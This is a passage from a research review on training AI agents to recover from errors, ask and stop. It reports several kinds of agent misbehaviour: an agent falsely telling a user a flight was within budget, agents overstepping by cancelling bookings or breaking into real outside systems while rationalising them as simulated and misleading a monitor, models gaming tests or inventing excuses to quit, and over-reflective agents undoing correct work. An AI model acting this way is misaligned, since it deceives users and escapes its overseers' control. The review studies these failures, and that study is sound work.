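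Both signals require only the agent's ordinary runs, but both can miss the same mistake. If all eight runs make it, the tree has no contrast between them, and if none of the runs repeats itself, there is no loop to detect.

### Credit for the fork and for the recovery

Li and Cai also use their tree to weight the steps of a run differently. The raw advantage of an action is the average reward of the runs that took it, minus the average reward of all the runs that reached the same point. Suppose eight runs of the archive task reach the empty listing, and their average reward is 0.5. Four check the folder and average 0.75, while the other four delete the log and average 0.25. The raw advantage is then +0.25 for checking and −0.25 for deleting.

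The program divides these values by their standard deviation across the batch, σ, and limits the result to between −1 and 1. Steps before the first fork get zero, and steps between forks keep the value from the most recent fork. A failed run is therefore not penalized for the steps it shares with every other run. But once a run no longer matches any other, all its remaining steps get the same value, even the mistakes. Long runs are unlikely to stay identical for many steps.

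A recovery attempt gets credit by comparison with the run it branched from:

*Â* = clip( (*r*(recovery) − *r*(original)) / σ, −1, 1 )

A single attempt can therefore teach the agent something, without a group of 16. However, the original run is chosen because it is the worst at its fork, and part of its low score may be bad luck. A second attempt would then tend to score higher even with a useless hint, and the agent would get credit for the improvement. GRPO avoids this by comparing attempts that all start from the same state. As with ReTerm's teacher guidance, the hint is not in the context when training updates the agent.

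### What ReflectPO changed

Li and Cai compared several training methods on two sizes of Qwen3. Reinforce++ scales advantages across the whole batch, and GiGPO compares actions taken from the same state. The table shows the average success rate (%) over both benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 33.2 | 39.6 |
| GRPO | 33.9 | 39.9 |
| Fission-GRPO | 32.0 | 42.0 |
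| Reinforce++ | 35.1 | 41.3 |
| GiGPO | 35.3 | 42.8 |
| ReflectPO | 36.6 | 45.4 |

Fission-GRPO helped the larger model here but made the smaller one perform worse than before training, so its gains seem to depend on the training tasks.

For the larger model, nearly half of ReflectPO's gain over Reinforce++ came from tree-based credit rather than from practising recovery. Adding this credit to Reinforce++ raised the score from 41.3% to 43.2%. Adding recovery branches from contrasts raised it to 45.3%, and adding loops as well raised it to 45.4%.

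The effect on recovery was small. Compared with Reinforce++ alone, the share of wrong steps that the larger model corrected was 2.5 points higher, and the share of its faulty runs that ended with every error corrected was 2.7 points higher. Reinforce++ alone had reduced the number of errors but barely changed either recovery rate.

That last result seems to contradict Zhu, Jin and colleagues, who found that ordinary reinforcement learning clearly improved recovery. Different measurements could explain this. Zhu, Jin and colleagues gave both models the same inserted errors, while Li and Cai counted whatever errors each model made. If training removes the easy errors first, the remaining ones are harder to repair, so an agent can improve without its recovery rate changing. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than an agent's own.

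Li and Cai illustrate the trained agent's recovery with a task about a spending limit. The agent converted 20,000 yuan into dollars and, in the same step, set the limit to 20,000 dollars. Both calls succeeded without a warning. The agent then noticed, without any hint, that it had used the wrong currency, and changed the limit to 2,857.14 dollars. Later in the same conversation, the user asked for a flight costing no more than 2,500 dollars. The booking tool returned no price. The agent noted in its reasoning that it couldn't confirm the cost, but told the user that the cost was within the allowable range.

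### Agent-Reflex: rules for recovery

Each hint in ReflectPO applies to a single run, whereas Dong and colleagues extract rules that apply to every task in an environment. They also train on faulty tools as well as the agent's own mistakes. They sorted the 24,510 error returns in their logs into eight categories. Unavailable servers accounted for 33.6%, refused permissions for 17.9%, timeouts for 14.7% and missing resources for 10.5%. The rest were invalid arguments, rate limits, network faults and general failures.

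They then built 557 simulated services, each with a database, working tools and 60 tasks, and replaced a fifth of the tool returns with faults from these families. Nine models of different sizes attempted the tasks. An analyser model compared successful and failed runs of the same task and turned the differences into 1,170 recovery rules. One rule for a hotel service is to treat a payment link as the start of a booking, not as proof of payment, and to reread the booking record.

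The rules supply three kinds of training example, all acted out by Qwen3-8B, the model in training:

- **Self-reflection:** the program restores the environment to the moment before the first wrong turn, shows the agent the matching rule, and lets it continue.
- **Skill recovery:** the agent starts the whole task again with the rule in view.
- **User correction:** a simulated user puts the rule into ordinary words, and the agent responds. Some of these users are vague or wrong, so that the agent doesn't learn to obey every correction.

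A verifier must accept the result in each case. Training then removes the rule from the first two kinds but keeps the user's message in the third, because a real agent would see that message.

These three kinds of example give less practice at repair than their names imply, because in none of them does the agent have to discover, unprompted, damage it has already done. When an example starts just before the first wrong turn, a tool may already have failed, so the agent can learn to handle that fault, but it has not yet made a mistake of its own. A fresh start removes the damage. In the third kind, the user notices the problem.

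### Adding distillation to the reward

After this fine-tuning, Dong and colleagues train the agent by reinforcement learning and expose two of every eight runs to tool faults. They calculate advantages across all eight runs as one group, whereas NoisyAgent calculates them separately for clean and noisy runs.

A second objective uses the rules again. Once the agent has finished a run without any rule, the same model reads the run with the rule for that environment in its prompt and scores each token the agent wrote. For each token, let

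Δ = log π(token | history, rule) − log π(token | history)

A positive Δ means that knowing the rule makes the token more likely. The weight is γ = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)), with β setting how sharply it responds, and training minimises

γ · [ log π(token | history, rule) − log π(token | history) ]

The first term in the brackets and the weight stay fixed, so lowering the loss can only raise the token's probability without the rule. With β = 1, a token with Δ = 2 gets a weight of 0.88, and one with Δ = −2 gets 0.12. The loss therefore mostly favours tokens that the rule supports. It also slightly raises the probability of tokens that go against the rule, and only the reinforcement-learning term can lower it.

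This is a form of distillation in which the model is its own teacher. It gives feedback on every token, whereas the verifier gives one score per run. It requires an extra reading of each run but no extra attempts.

### Results under noise

Agent-Reflex had the highest average of the 8-billion-parameter agents on *AgentNoiseBench*, the benchmark used to test NoisyAgent. EnvScaler in the table was trained on many simulated services without this work on reflection. All figures are in percent.

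| Agent | τ²-bench with noise | VitaBench with noise | Average with noise | Average without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 4.4 | 12.3 | 18.8 |
| EnvScaler | 27.1 | 9.3 | 18.2 | 26.9 |
| NoisyAgent | 37.6 | 14.2 | 25.9 | 29.1 |
| Agent-Reflex | 45.9 | 12.3 | 29.1 | 39.8 |

NoisyAgent's results with noise come from its own developers, who trained it on the same domains as the test. This training gives it an advantage, and it leads on VitaBench, a set of delivery, shopping and travel tasks.

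Agent-Reflex has most of its lead even without noise. With noise, it keeps 73% of its normal score, compared with 68% for EnvScaler, 65% for the original model and 89% for NoisyAgent. The NoisyAgent figure is approximate because its score without noise appears to come from Dong and colleagues' reproduction of the agent. Agent-Reflex is the better agent overall, but by this measure it is only modestly more robust than EnvScaler and less robust than NoisyAgent. It compares more favourably on how often noise threw the agent off course, which happened in 28.5% of its runs, 44.8% of EnvScaler's and 56.1% of the original model's.

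Dong and colleagues also removed one component at a time:

| Version | τ²-bench with noise | VitaBench with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 45.9 | 12.3 |
| Without self-reflection examples | 41.3 | 8.9 |
| Without skill-recovery examples | 42.4 | 10.2 |
| Without user corrections | 43.0 | 10.9 |
| Without distillation | 43.7 | 9.5 |
| Distillation without the weight γ | 44.5 | 10.4 |

Every component helped, and the self-reflection examples helped most. Removing one kind of example also shrinks the training set, which may account for some of the drop in score. Even without the self-reflection examples, the agent scored 14 points higher than EnvScaler on τ²-bench, so no single component explains the result.

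The logged faults that Dong and colleagues inserted were all visible error returns. Yet among the kinds of tool noise, the trained agent had its largest lead on misleading returns, which look valid and raise no error. This is some evidence that training with visible faults can help with silent ones. The rules may explain part of the lead, since many of them require the agent to recheck a record even when a call appears to have succeeded.

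## Does the reflection help, or only the extra practice?

A recovery run can teach a student several things at once. The run in the archive example contains a diagnosis of the empty archive, the commands that repair it, and another demonstration of how to finish the task. If a student trained on such runs completes more tasks, any of these could be the reason.

Papers on recovery training often merge three comparisons that answer different questions. The first compares training on recoveries with training on clean runs, to test whether practice in error states adds anything to ordinary practice. The second compares training on the same corrective actions with and without the written reflection, to test whether the reflection itself helps. The third compares a model trained to reflect with one only prompted to reflect, to test whether the training is necessary.

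### Recoveries against clean runs

For the first comparison, Hu and colleagues trained a second copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on clean demonstrations instead of ReRail's recoveries, with the same token budget. The table gives the results in percent.

| Training | Noticed the error | Recovered | Success from a normal start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 0.35 | 9.2 |
| Clean demonstrations | 22.2 | 0.35 | 13.8 |
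| Recoveries | 31.9 | 10.3 | 24.5 |

Training on clean demonstrations made the model better at the tasks but no better at recovering from errors. It recovered from 2 of 571 error states both before and after that training, compared with 59 after training on recoveries. That difference is too large to be due to chance, even though many of the states come from the same failed runs. The model therefore learned something from practice in error states that it didn't learn from an equal amount of clean practice.

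Something other than the written diagnoses may have caused the improvement. The recoveries also contain different actions, such as reopening an application, rereading a record and replacing a wrong value. They all come from tasks that some model had failed, so they may cover harder material than the clean demonstrations. That could help explain why training on the recoveries raised success on tasks started normally by 15 points, while training on the clean demonstrations raised it by less than 5.

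The mathematics experiments in *Reflective Recovery* give a rough idea of how much ordinary practice contributes. Chen and colleagues trained models on either recoveries, which continue from failed solutions, or the same number of ordinary correct solutions. Over seven benchmarks, the correct solutions raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by an average of 2.7 points, and the recoveries raised it by 4.2. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the gains were 2.6 and 4.0 points. At both sizes, ordinary practice produced about two-thirds as much gain as the recoveries.

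Some of the remaining third may come from the choice of problems, because a problem enters the recovery set only if the model has failed it at least once. The results also vary with the amount of data. On AIME 2025, the model trained on ordinary solutions scored 35.3% with 8,000 examples and 30.0% with 10,000. That 5.3-point difference makes the 2.8-point advantage of recoveries on this test less convincing.

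### Reflections on people's errors and on agents' errors

Bu and colleagues tested whether it matters whose errors the reflections are about. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 100,000 steps at a time, drawn from their own RoTS data and from Wang and colleagues' OpenCUA recordings of people, which include reflections on those people's mistakes. The results are again in percent.

| Ordinary steps | Reflective steps | Acknowledged the error | Recovered | OSWorld success | Success in all four runs |
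|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 human | None | 15.6 | 10.4 | 15.3 | 7.8 |
| 90,000 human | 10,000 human | 17.2 | 11.5 | 16.1 | 8.4 |
| 90,000 human | 10,000 RoTS | 26.6 | 19.5 | 18.8 | 11.6 |
| 90,000 RoTS | 10,000 RoTS | 32.1 | 22.1 | 21.4 | 14.1 |

Adding human reflections raised recovery by about one point. Replacing them with reflections on agents' errors raised it by another eight points, although this changed only a tenth of the training data. Bu and colleagues conclude that the reflections have to match the errors agents make. This fits the finding in an earlier section that models trained on inserted arithmetic errors often missed their own mistakes.

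The two sets of reflections differ in more than the type of error, though. Qwen3-VL-Plus carried out the recoveries in RoTS, while people carried out the actions in the OpenCUA recordings, and different models wrote the reasoning. The comparison shows that the RoTS examples are better training material, and a mismatch in errors is a plausible reason.

### Too much reflection

Too many reflective steps can lower performance. Bu and colleagues also varied the share of reflective steps from 0% to 30%, keeping the total at 100,000. A share of 10% gave the best result, 21.4% success on OSWorld. At 30%, success fell to 14.8%, lower than with no reflective steps.

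Since the total was fixed, the 30% version also had 20,000 fewer ordinary steps than the best one, which may account for some of the drop. The result still matters in practice, because about 700,000 of the 2.2 million usable steps that RoTS collected were reflective, or nearly a third. Training on that data without changing the mix would have put the share close to the level that did harm.

A student that can't tell two situations apart learns to respond to them in the proportions it saw in training. If 30% of its examples contain a reflection on an error, it may start to find errors where there are none. Bu and colleagues call this "over-reflection" and describe a case in which their agent was shopping for discounted men's shirts. When a page failed to load completely, the agent took it for the wrong page and went back twice, although it could have continued from where it was.

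False alarms can easily outnumber real ones because most steps are correct. Suppose an agent makes an error on 50 of every 1,000 steps and notices 30 of them. If it also suspects an error on 5% of the 950 correct steps, it raises about 48 false alarms, so roughly 60% of its alarms are false. Each false alarm wastes at least a few steps, and at worst the agent undoes correct work.

Takeover tests can't reveal this drawback, because every run in them contains an error. The ReRail variant that redid earlier work indiscriminately even scored higher on these tests than the full version.

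### The same actions with and without the text

A developer could test reflection directly by training two students on the same broken archives and corrective commands, but giving only one of them the diagnosis. A third student could get text of equal length that describes the screen without diagnosing anything, to separate the effect of the diagnosis from the effect of writing more. The developer would then test all three from error states and from a normal start.

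Several of the projects described so far lack this control. Su and colleagues did not train a version without the diagnosis, and Liu and colleagues did not train one without the written expectations. The OpenCUA experiments come closer, because the models with longer and shorter reasoning learned from the same human actions. However, the longer reasoning contained more planning as well as more reflection.

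A closer match comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, who added reflections to an expert's actions without changing those actions. At each state *s* in an expert's run, the student proposes a few alternatives to the expert's action *a*, and the program carries them out to see what happens. The same student model then compares the results and writes an explanation *c* of why the expert's action was better. Training minimises

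−log π(*c*, *a* | *s*)

together with the usual loss on the expert's runs. In a shopping task, for instance, the expert might choose a blue shirt for $15 and the student a red one for $30. The explanation would note that the red shirt exceeds the $20 budget.

The researchers also trained a version that learned from the same kind of trial without reflection. It first learned to predict the result of each action, and then to imitate the expert. Another version, in the style of STaR, learned explanations that the model had written without trying the alternatives. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Llama-3.1-8B completed.

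| What the model learned | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Expert actions | 47.3 | 80.5 |
| Expert actions, with explanations written without trying alternatives | 25.0 | 74.2 |
| Expert actions, with explanations based on tried alternatives | 58.2 | 85.2 |
| Results of actions first, then expert actions | 58.6 | 85.9 |

Explanations helped only when they were based on what had happened in the environment. Those written without that evidence hurt performance, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that they contained invented facts. But the version that learned the results without writing any reflection did just as well on these two tasks, so most of the benefit here seems to come from seeing what the actions led to.

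Across eight environments and three models, reflection beat plain imitation in all 24 combinations, by 0.6 to 15.0 points. Its average gain was 6.5 points, compared with 5.0 for learning to predict results. Reflection did better than prediction in 13 combinations, worse in 9 and equally well in 2. Its advantage was clearest in travel planning, where it gained 12.8 to 15.0 points and prediction gained 5.5 to 8.9. An itinerary has to satisfy several constraints at once, and a written comparison can show which of them an action would break.

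These experiments are good evidence that reflective text can improve an agent's choices, but they don't test recovery. Every training example starts from a state that the expert reached, before any mistake, so the student learns why it shouldn't buy the red shirt but gets no practice in correcting that mistake after making it.

### How often reflection changes an answer

Researchers have doubted that models can correct themselves by thinking again. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported that language models often fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. SCoRe, a 2024 method, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to improve its first answer in a second attempt, without outside feedback at test time.

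Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured what reflection does in models already trained to reason at length. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight models and marked every point where a model reached a possible answer. They counted everything the model wrote after its first possible answer as reflection.

More than 90% of these reflections confirmed the answer the model already had. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where reflection would have been more useful.

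Training on reflection still helped, mostly by improving the models' first answers. Kang and colleagues cut correct solutions off at the first through sixth answers, which gave six datasets with increasing amounts of reflection. All six had 28 million tokens, so those with more reflection covered fewer problems. Averaged over two student models, accuracy was 4.05 points higher with the most reflection than with the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later corrections for 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that the additional reflection shows the student more ways to approach a problem.

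They then tested whether models learn to correct themselves from examples of successful correction. Using about 6,000 problems, they trained student models on solutions that fixed a wrong answer, solutions that only confirmed a right one, or mixtures of the two. After training only on confirmations, Llama 3.1 8B followed a wrong answer with a right one 5.0% of the time, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 4.1% of the time. Training only on corrections made little difference, with rates of 5.3% for Llama and 3.6% for Qwen.

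This is the most serious evidence against the usual account of reflection training, but it covers only part of what reflection can do. If a model notices and fixes a mistake mid-solution, before reaching an answer, Kang and colleagues count the result as a successful first try. Their measure therefore misses the early correction that would matter most to an agent.

### What the environment adds

Mathematics also differs from computer use because nothing new arrives while the model reflects. A model that rechecks its arithmetic has the same problem and the same working in front of it, and it relies on the same abilities that produced the mistake. An agent gets an observation after every action, and that observation can be evidence of an error. By Bayes' rule,

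odds of an error after the observation = odds before × P(observation | error) / P(observation | no error)

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent has misplaced its list, or odds of 1 to 19, and that the archive listing shows an empty folder in 90% of cases when the list is misplaced and 1% when it isn't. An empty folder is then 90 times as likely if the list is misplaced, so seeing one raises the odds to 90 to 19, a probability of 83%. An agent that reads the listing therefore has good evidence of a mistake without needing to be especially good at self-criticism. BacktrackAgent, for example, lost almost all of its gain without access to the page that followed each action.

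If the error is silent, the observation is about as likely with the error as without it, so the ratio is close to 1 and the agent is in the same position as the mathematics model. Reflection can still help by leading the agent to look for evidence, as when the agent trained with ReTerm doubted its success message and opened its web page in a real browser. Listing the archive before deleting the log is a similar check. For an agent, a reflection that proposes such a check may be more useful than one that only reconsiders the plan.

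Better first choices may nevertheless explain much of the improvement in agents too. An agent that is good at repairing errors should benefit more than others from extra steps. Bu and colleagues credit reflection for RoTS-7B's 4.6-point gain on OSWorld when the limit rose from 15 steps to 50. But OpenCUA-7B gained 3.9 points from a similar increase. RoTS-32B gained 4.6 points and OpenCUA-32B gained 4.4, so RoTS-32B's lead grew only from 13.1 points with 15 steps to 13.3 with the higher limit. Most of that lead must therefore come from better actions or from repairs quick enough to fit into 15 steps.

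A higher success rate from a normal start is poor evidence of better recovery, because the agent may have avoided the error with a better first try. This problem doesn't affect the gains in takeover tests, where the error has already happened.

### Training against prompting

If a prompt can make an agent reflect as well as training can, developers have little reason to pay for recovery data. In Su and colleagues' tests with broken tool calls, a prompt alone helped less than training, but neither method repaired many of the calls.

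Zhang and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.1-8B reason longer before acting. Without further training, the model's success rate rose from 0% to 1.6% on WebShop and from 25.0% to 28.4% on ALFWorld. For the version trained to imitate the expert, it fell from 47.3% to 0% on WebShop and from 80.5% to 25.8% on ALFWorld. The expert's runs contained no reasoning, and the trained model could no longer combine long reasoning with the actions it had learned. An agent trained on actions alone may therefore be unable to benefit from a prompt to reflect.

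Tsui's experiments with planted errors suggest the opposite. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by more than fine-tuning did. But the researcher chose where to add the word, while an agent at work has to decide for itself when to reflect.

Dong and colleagues compared several approaches to tool use based on Qwen3-8B. Over five sets of tasks, the original model averaged 40.2, the same model with Reflexion's prompts averaged 44.7, and Agent-Reflex averaged 58.6. Agent-Reflex had been trained to reflect, but it had also practised in many simulated services. The prompted model had neither kind of training. EnvScaler, which had such practice but no training in reflection, averaged 50.9, so more than half of Agent-Reflex's gain over the original model was possible without training it to reflect.

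In the same comparison, Agent-R, which joins failed runs to successful ones, averaged 40.1. This is no better than the model before training and worse than the model with Reflexion's prompts. Agent-R's score rose from 26.2 to 30.6 on the customer-service tasks in τ²-bench but fell from 11.4 to 7.3 on VitaBench.

This result is weak evidence against Agent-R because Dong and colleagues had to rebuild the method themselves. Yuan and colleagues had released neither a trained model of this size nor their training data, and they had tested the method on different tasks. A mistake in the reconstruction, or settings that don't suit the new tasks, would produce the same low score as a method that doesn't work. Researchers also have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own. Yuan and colleagues had the same incentive when they reported that Agent-R beat its baselines, so an independent group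 would need to test both methods with equal care.

### Teachers, length, computing and judges

A strong teacher can improve a student through its actions alone, whatever the content of its reflections. GPT-5.6-Terra produced about a fifth of ReRail's recoveries, and Hu and colleagues didn't train a version on only the student's own recoveries. But teacher strength can't explain every gain. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the student wrote its own explanations, and in *Reflective Recovery*, the student produced its own continuations. For Agent-Reflex, a stronger model wrote the recovery rules, but Qwen3-8B carried out all the runs it was trained on.

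Reflection also makes a model write more before it acts, and the extra computation may help whatever the model writes. Kang and colleagues equalised the length of the training data but not of the students' output. Students trained on the most reflection wrote about 5,600 more tokens of it per solution than those trained on the least. The best evidence that length isn't enough comes from Zhang and colleagues. Training on explanations written without trying alternatives also made their student write before acting, but its success fell.

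Matching the amount of training data doesn't account for the compute used to produce it. ReRail made up to 25 attempts at each error state, and the same compute could have produced more, or more varied, clean runs. The comparison in RoTS is fairer because both methods had a similar budget for runs. Adding repairs of failed runs led to better recovery than collecting more separate attempts.

A language-model judge that looks for reports that something has gone wrong will give a higher awareness score to a student trained to write them, even if the student doesn't detect more errors. In Hu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6-Terra judged both awareness and task success, and had also written part of the training data. Its awareness judgements matched people's in 92.2% of 245 runs, and Claude Opus 5 showed similar biases when it judged the same runs. But those runs came from the six original agents,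 so they don't show whether GPT-5.6-Terra favours a student that has learned to write like it.

OSWorld avoids this problem because a program checks the result of each task. Replacing human reflections with those from RoTS raised the OSWorld score by 2.7 points.

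## When the agent should stop, undo or ask

Most recovery tests count a run as recovered if the agent finishes the task. Dokme and colleagues found that this can credit agents that leave the damage in place. It can also penalise agents that behave correctly, because some tasks shouldn't be finished. For example, if the log in the archive task belonged to another team and the agent had no right to delete it, an agent that stopped and reported this would fail the test, while one that forced the deletion would pass.

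### What an unexpected observation can mean

Recovery training mostly treats an unexpected observation as a fault to repair. Such an observation can also mean that the agent lacks permission, has misunderstood the situation, or has already done harm.

| What the observation means | Example | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|
| There is a fault to fix | The archive contains an empty folder | Find the missing file, rebuild the archive and continue |
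| The agent lacks permission | The system refuses to delete a log that belongs to another team | Leave the log alone, explain what deleting it would do, and ask for approval |
| The agent's picture of the situation is wrong | A user wants a briefing on a draft law approved in 2024, but the register gives the approved version as 2025 | Check once more, then report the conflict before writing the briefing |
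| The damage is already done | The agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data to a public channel | Delete the post, check who still has access, and tell the people affected |

The briefing comes from *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and the spreadsheet from *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026).

The same error message can have any of these four causes. If the agent can't delete a log file, it may have typed the wrong path, or its account may lack permission. A running service may still need the file, or the agent may have changed the file's permissions itself ten steps earlier. The agent has to find the cause before it can choose whether to repair the error, ask or stop.

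*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes how an agent can pause usefully. If a required detail is missing, the agent should name it and ask for it. If it can't confirm the state of the environment, it should make one limited check and hand the task over if that fails. Before making a binding commitment that nobody has approved, it should state the consequences and ask for approval.

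### What a completion reward teaches

Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 for anything else, and the agent has a probability *p* of passing if it continues. Its expected reward is *p* if it continues and 0 if it stops, so it never gains by stopping, however small *p* is.

Two 2026 papers on reasoning models, both with the main title *Knowing When to Quit*, change this calculation. The one on abandoning futile reasoning scores a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. If a correct answer still earns 1, the expected score for carrying on is *p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above one half. The one on a formal theory of abstention gives stopping a fixed reward between 0 and 1. If we ignore its penalty for drifting from the original model, stopping is better whenever *p* is below that reward.

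If a model hardly ever refuses, reinforcement learning has few refusals to reward. The paper on futile reasoning therefore copies each failed solution, replaces the final answer in the copy with a refusal, and trains the model on both versions. Because the two versions share the same reasoning, training can compare the refusal directly with the wrong answer.

A reward for stopping isn't enough when a forbidden action works. If using administrator rights would always delete the log, *p* is 1 and stopping can't earn a higher reward than forcing the deletion. If 15 of 16 attempts stop and report the problem while one forces the deletion and passes, GRPO strongly reinforces the violation and discourages all 15 correct stops. To prevent this, the verifier has to check whether the agent followed the rule as well as whether the task succeeded.

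Xie and colleagues discarded teacher recoveries that broke an explicit rule of the task. In their later reinforcement learning stage, the reward comes only from the task verifier, so this stage enforces only the rules the verifier tests.

Common benchmarks have the same weakness. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call the resulting incentive to proceed "compliance bias". They cite Kapoor and colleagues' observation that graders for web agents give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. They also tested a program outside the model that blocks tool calls whose preconditions aren't met. Across 144 scenarios and seven model families, it blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and left 75% to 92% of authorised scenarios usable.

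### Seeing a reason to stop, and stopping

Liu and colleagues wrote 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments to test whether agents stop at the right time. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a missing parameter or a conflicting record, that makes it right to act in one and wrong in the other. When acting is wrong, the agent has to refuse or ask for clarification before taking the critical action. It must handle both tasks correctly to get a pair right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses gets none right.

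The 17 models averaged 80.6% on the tasks they should do and 59.1% on those they should decline. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, at 28%, and missing tools the easiest, at 67%. Models that were better at acting weren't generally better at stopping. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved mainly at stopping, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at stopping.

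On some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only during the run. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had seen the reason in a tool result and carried on. One task asked agents to cancel a flight and book another, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which could leave a traveller with no flight.

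Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, found a similar gap between recognising a problem and acting on it. They altered terminal tasks so that no legitimate solution existed, for example by asking for eleven records when there were only five. GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks, but it also stopped, gave the correct reason and avoided inventing a result in only 26. In takeover tests, too, agents often acknowledged an error without repairing it. Training an agent to write better diagnoses may therefore do little to help it decide when to stop, unless the training also covers what to do after the diagnosis.

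### Learning to ask

An agent often doesn't need to stop altogether if someone can supply the missing information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removes or obscures three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Most of the gaps become apparent only once the agent starts work. The agent can ask a simulated human, a language model that answers only questions targeting one of the gaps.

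When given all the information, four leading models solved between 75% and 89% of tasks within three attempts, averaged over the two kinds of task. When they had to decide for themselves what to ask, they solved between 4% and 24%. The two GPT models seldom asked. Claude Opus 4.6 asked more often, but in one class of its failures on database tasks, it wrote that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway 45% of the time.

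The benchmark penalises needless questions as well as missing ones. Precision, *P*, is the share of questions that address a real gap, and recall, *R*, is the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolve. They combine into

Ask-F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose an agent asks 50 questions, but only four are useful, and those four resolve four of the five gaps. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, which gives it a score of 14.5%.

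Trinh and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B to ask questions. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a further reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. Under the per-question rewards alone, the expected reward for asking is positive when a question has more than a one in four chance of being useful. After training on 120 tasks of one kind, the model asked better questions and solved more of the 30 held-out tasks. It also improved at the other kind of task, though by less.

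The reward didn't include task success, so the extra solutions came from better questions. But every task was designed to be unsolvable without answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the trained model would interrupt people needlessly during ordinary work.

Training or selecting agents only for stopping can make them worse at feasible tasks, much as too many reflective examples led one desktop agent to see errors that weren't there. Chen and colleagues searched for better versions of the program around GPT-5.5, changing its prompts and stopping rules but not the model. Selecting only for correct stopping raised the score on blocked terminal tasks from 45.3% to 93.8%, but the selection used those same tasks. On new customer-service tasks, the same kind of selection left correct stopping at 25.0% and cut success on feasible tasks from 59.4% to 28.1%. A version selected for both goals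 kept the 59.4% success rate and stopped correctly in 31.3% of blocked tasks, which is only two more tasks out of 32. The main benefit of selecting for both was therefore avoiding the drop in success on feasible tasks.

### When agents explained the evidence away

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. The models saw plenty of evidence that their surroundings were real, but in the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept concluding that its surroundings were simulated.

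Mythos 5 could read this evidence correctly. Anthropic showed each tool result on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% came from real systems. During the original run, the model clearly said that the systems were real for only about 1% of its actions. When researchers replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more often that they might be, but behaved much the same. Only an explicit statement that it had reached the public internet reliably made it abandon its plan, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to continue.

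Mythos 5's own recent actions seem to have contributed. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch made it stop in 90% of replays when placed immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when placed three turns earlier. In the running-total experiments, reasoning before each answer kept past errors from leading to new ones. Mythos 5 was also reasoning throughout, but it used some of that reasoning to justify continuing. Its explanations misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which flagged about 1% of its actions when the monitor could read the reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't.

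Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake by assuming that the exercise covered its target, which it recognised as a real company. It questioned this assumption in only 1.5% of replays. When researchers asked who had given permission, it acknowledged every time that nobody had.

Some of the models would have stopped if they had been able to. An internal research model began exploring other systems after its assigned target shut down. Anthropic replayed that moment with a command that let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, and the model quit within four turns every time. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to quit when its task became impossible, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times during a run in which it also broke into outside systems.

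OpenAI wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that persistence gives long-running models more chances to take unwanted actions. In October, the company described further cases that over-persistence might explain. These accounts do not link the behaviour to recovery training, and Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning.

### Training on tasks with no permitted solution

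Anthropic found a kind of training that seems to reduce it. Developers add a legitimate obstacle that makes an ordinary task impossible, and reward the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the obstacle. They had a few such tasks ready for Mythos 5 but left them out of the final version, partly because they suspected the tasks made the model lazy. They also penalized that version for asking unnecessary clarifying questions, and staff found it more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake and no longer thinks they were a major cause of laziness.

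In a later experiment, Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it further on a wider set of tasks about respecting boundaries. A model grader scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. The average was 5.2 before this additional training and 2.8 after it, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This is encouraging, but the training set also included tasks that were not impossible, and the test used only 12 scenarios, run five times each.

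Anthropic's classifiers flagged milder biased reasoning in about 2% to 3% of episodes in Mythos 5's training runs. In 42.1% of the flagged episodes, the model argued that the tests wouldn't check something. A reward based only on a verifier might encourage this, but the overall rate didn't rise during training, so the rewards may not have been the cause. In another 18.6% of the flagged episodes, the model made up an excuse to give up. Training that rewards stopping therefore has to verify that the obstacle is real and include similar tasks that the agent can and should finish.

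### What people want after harm

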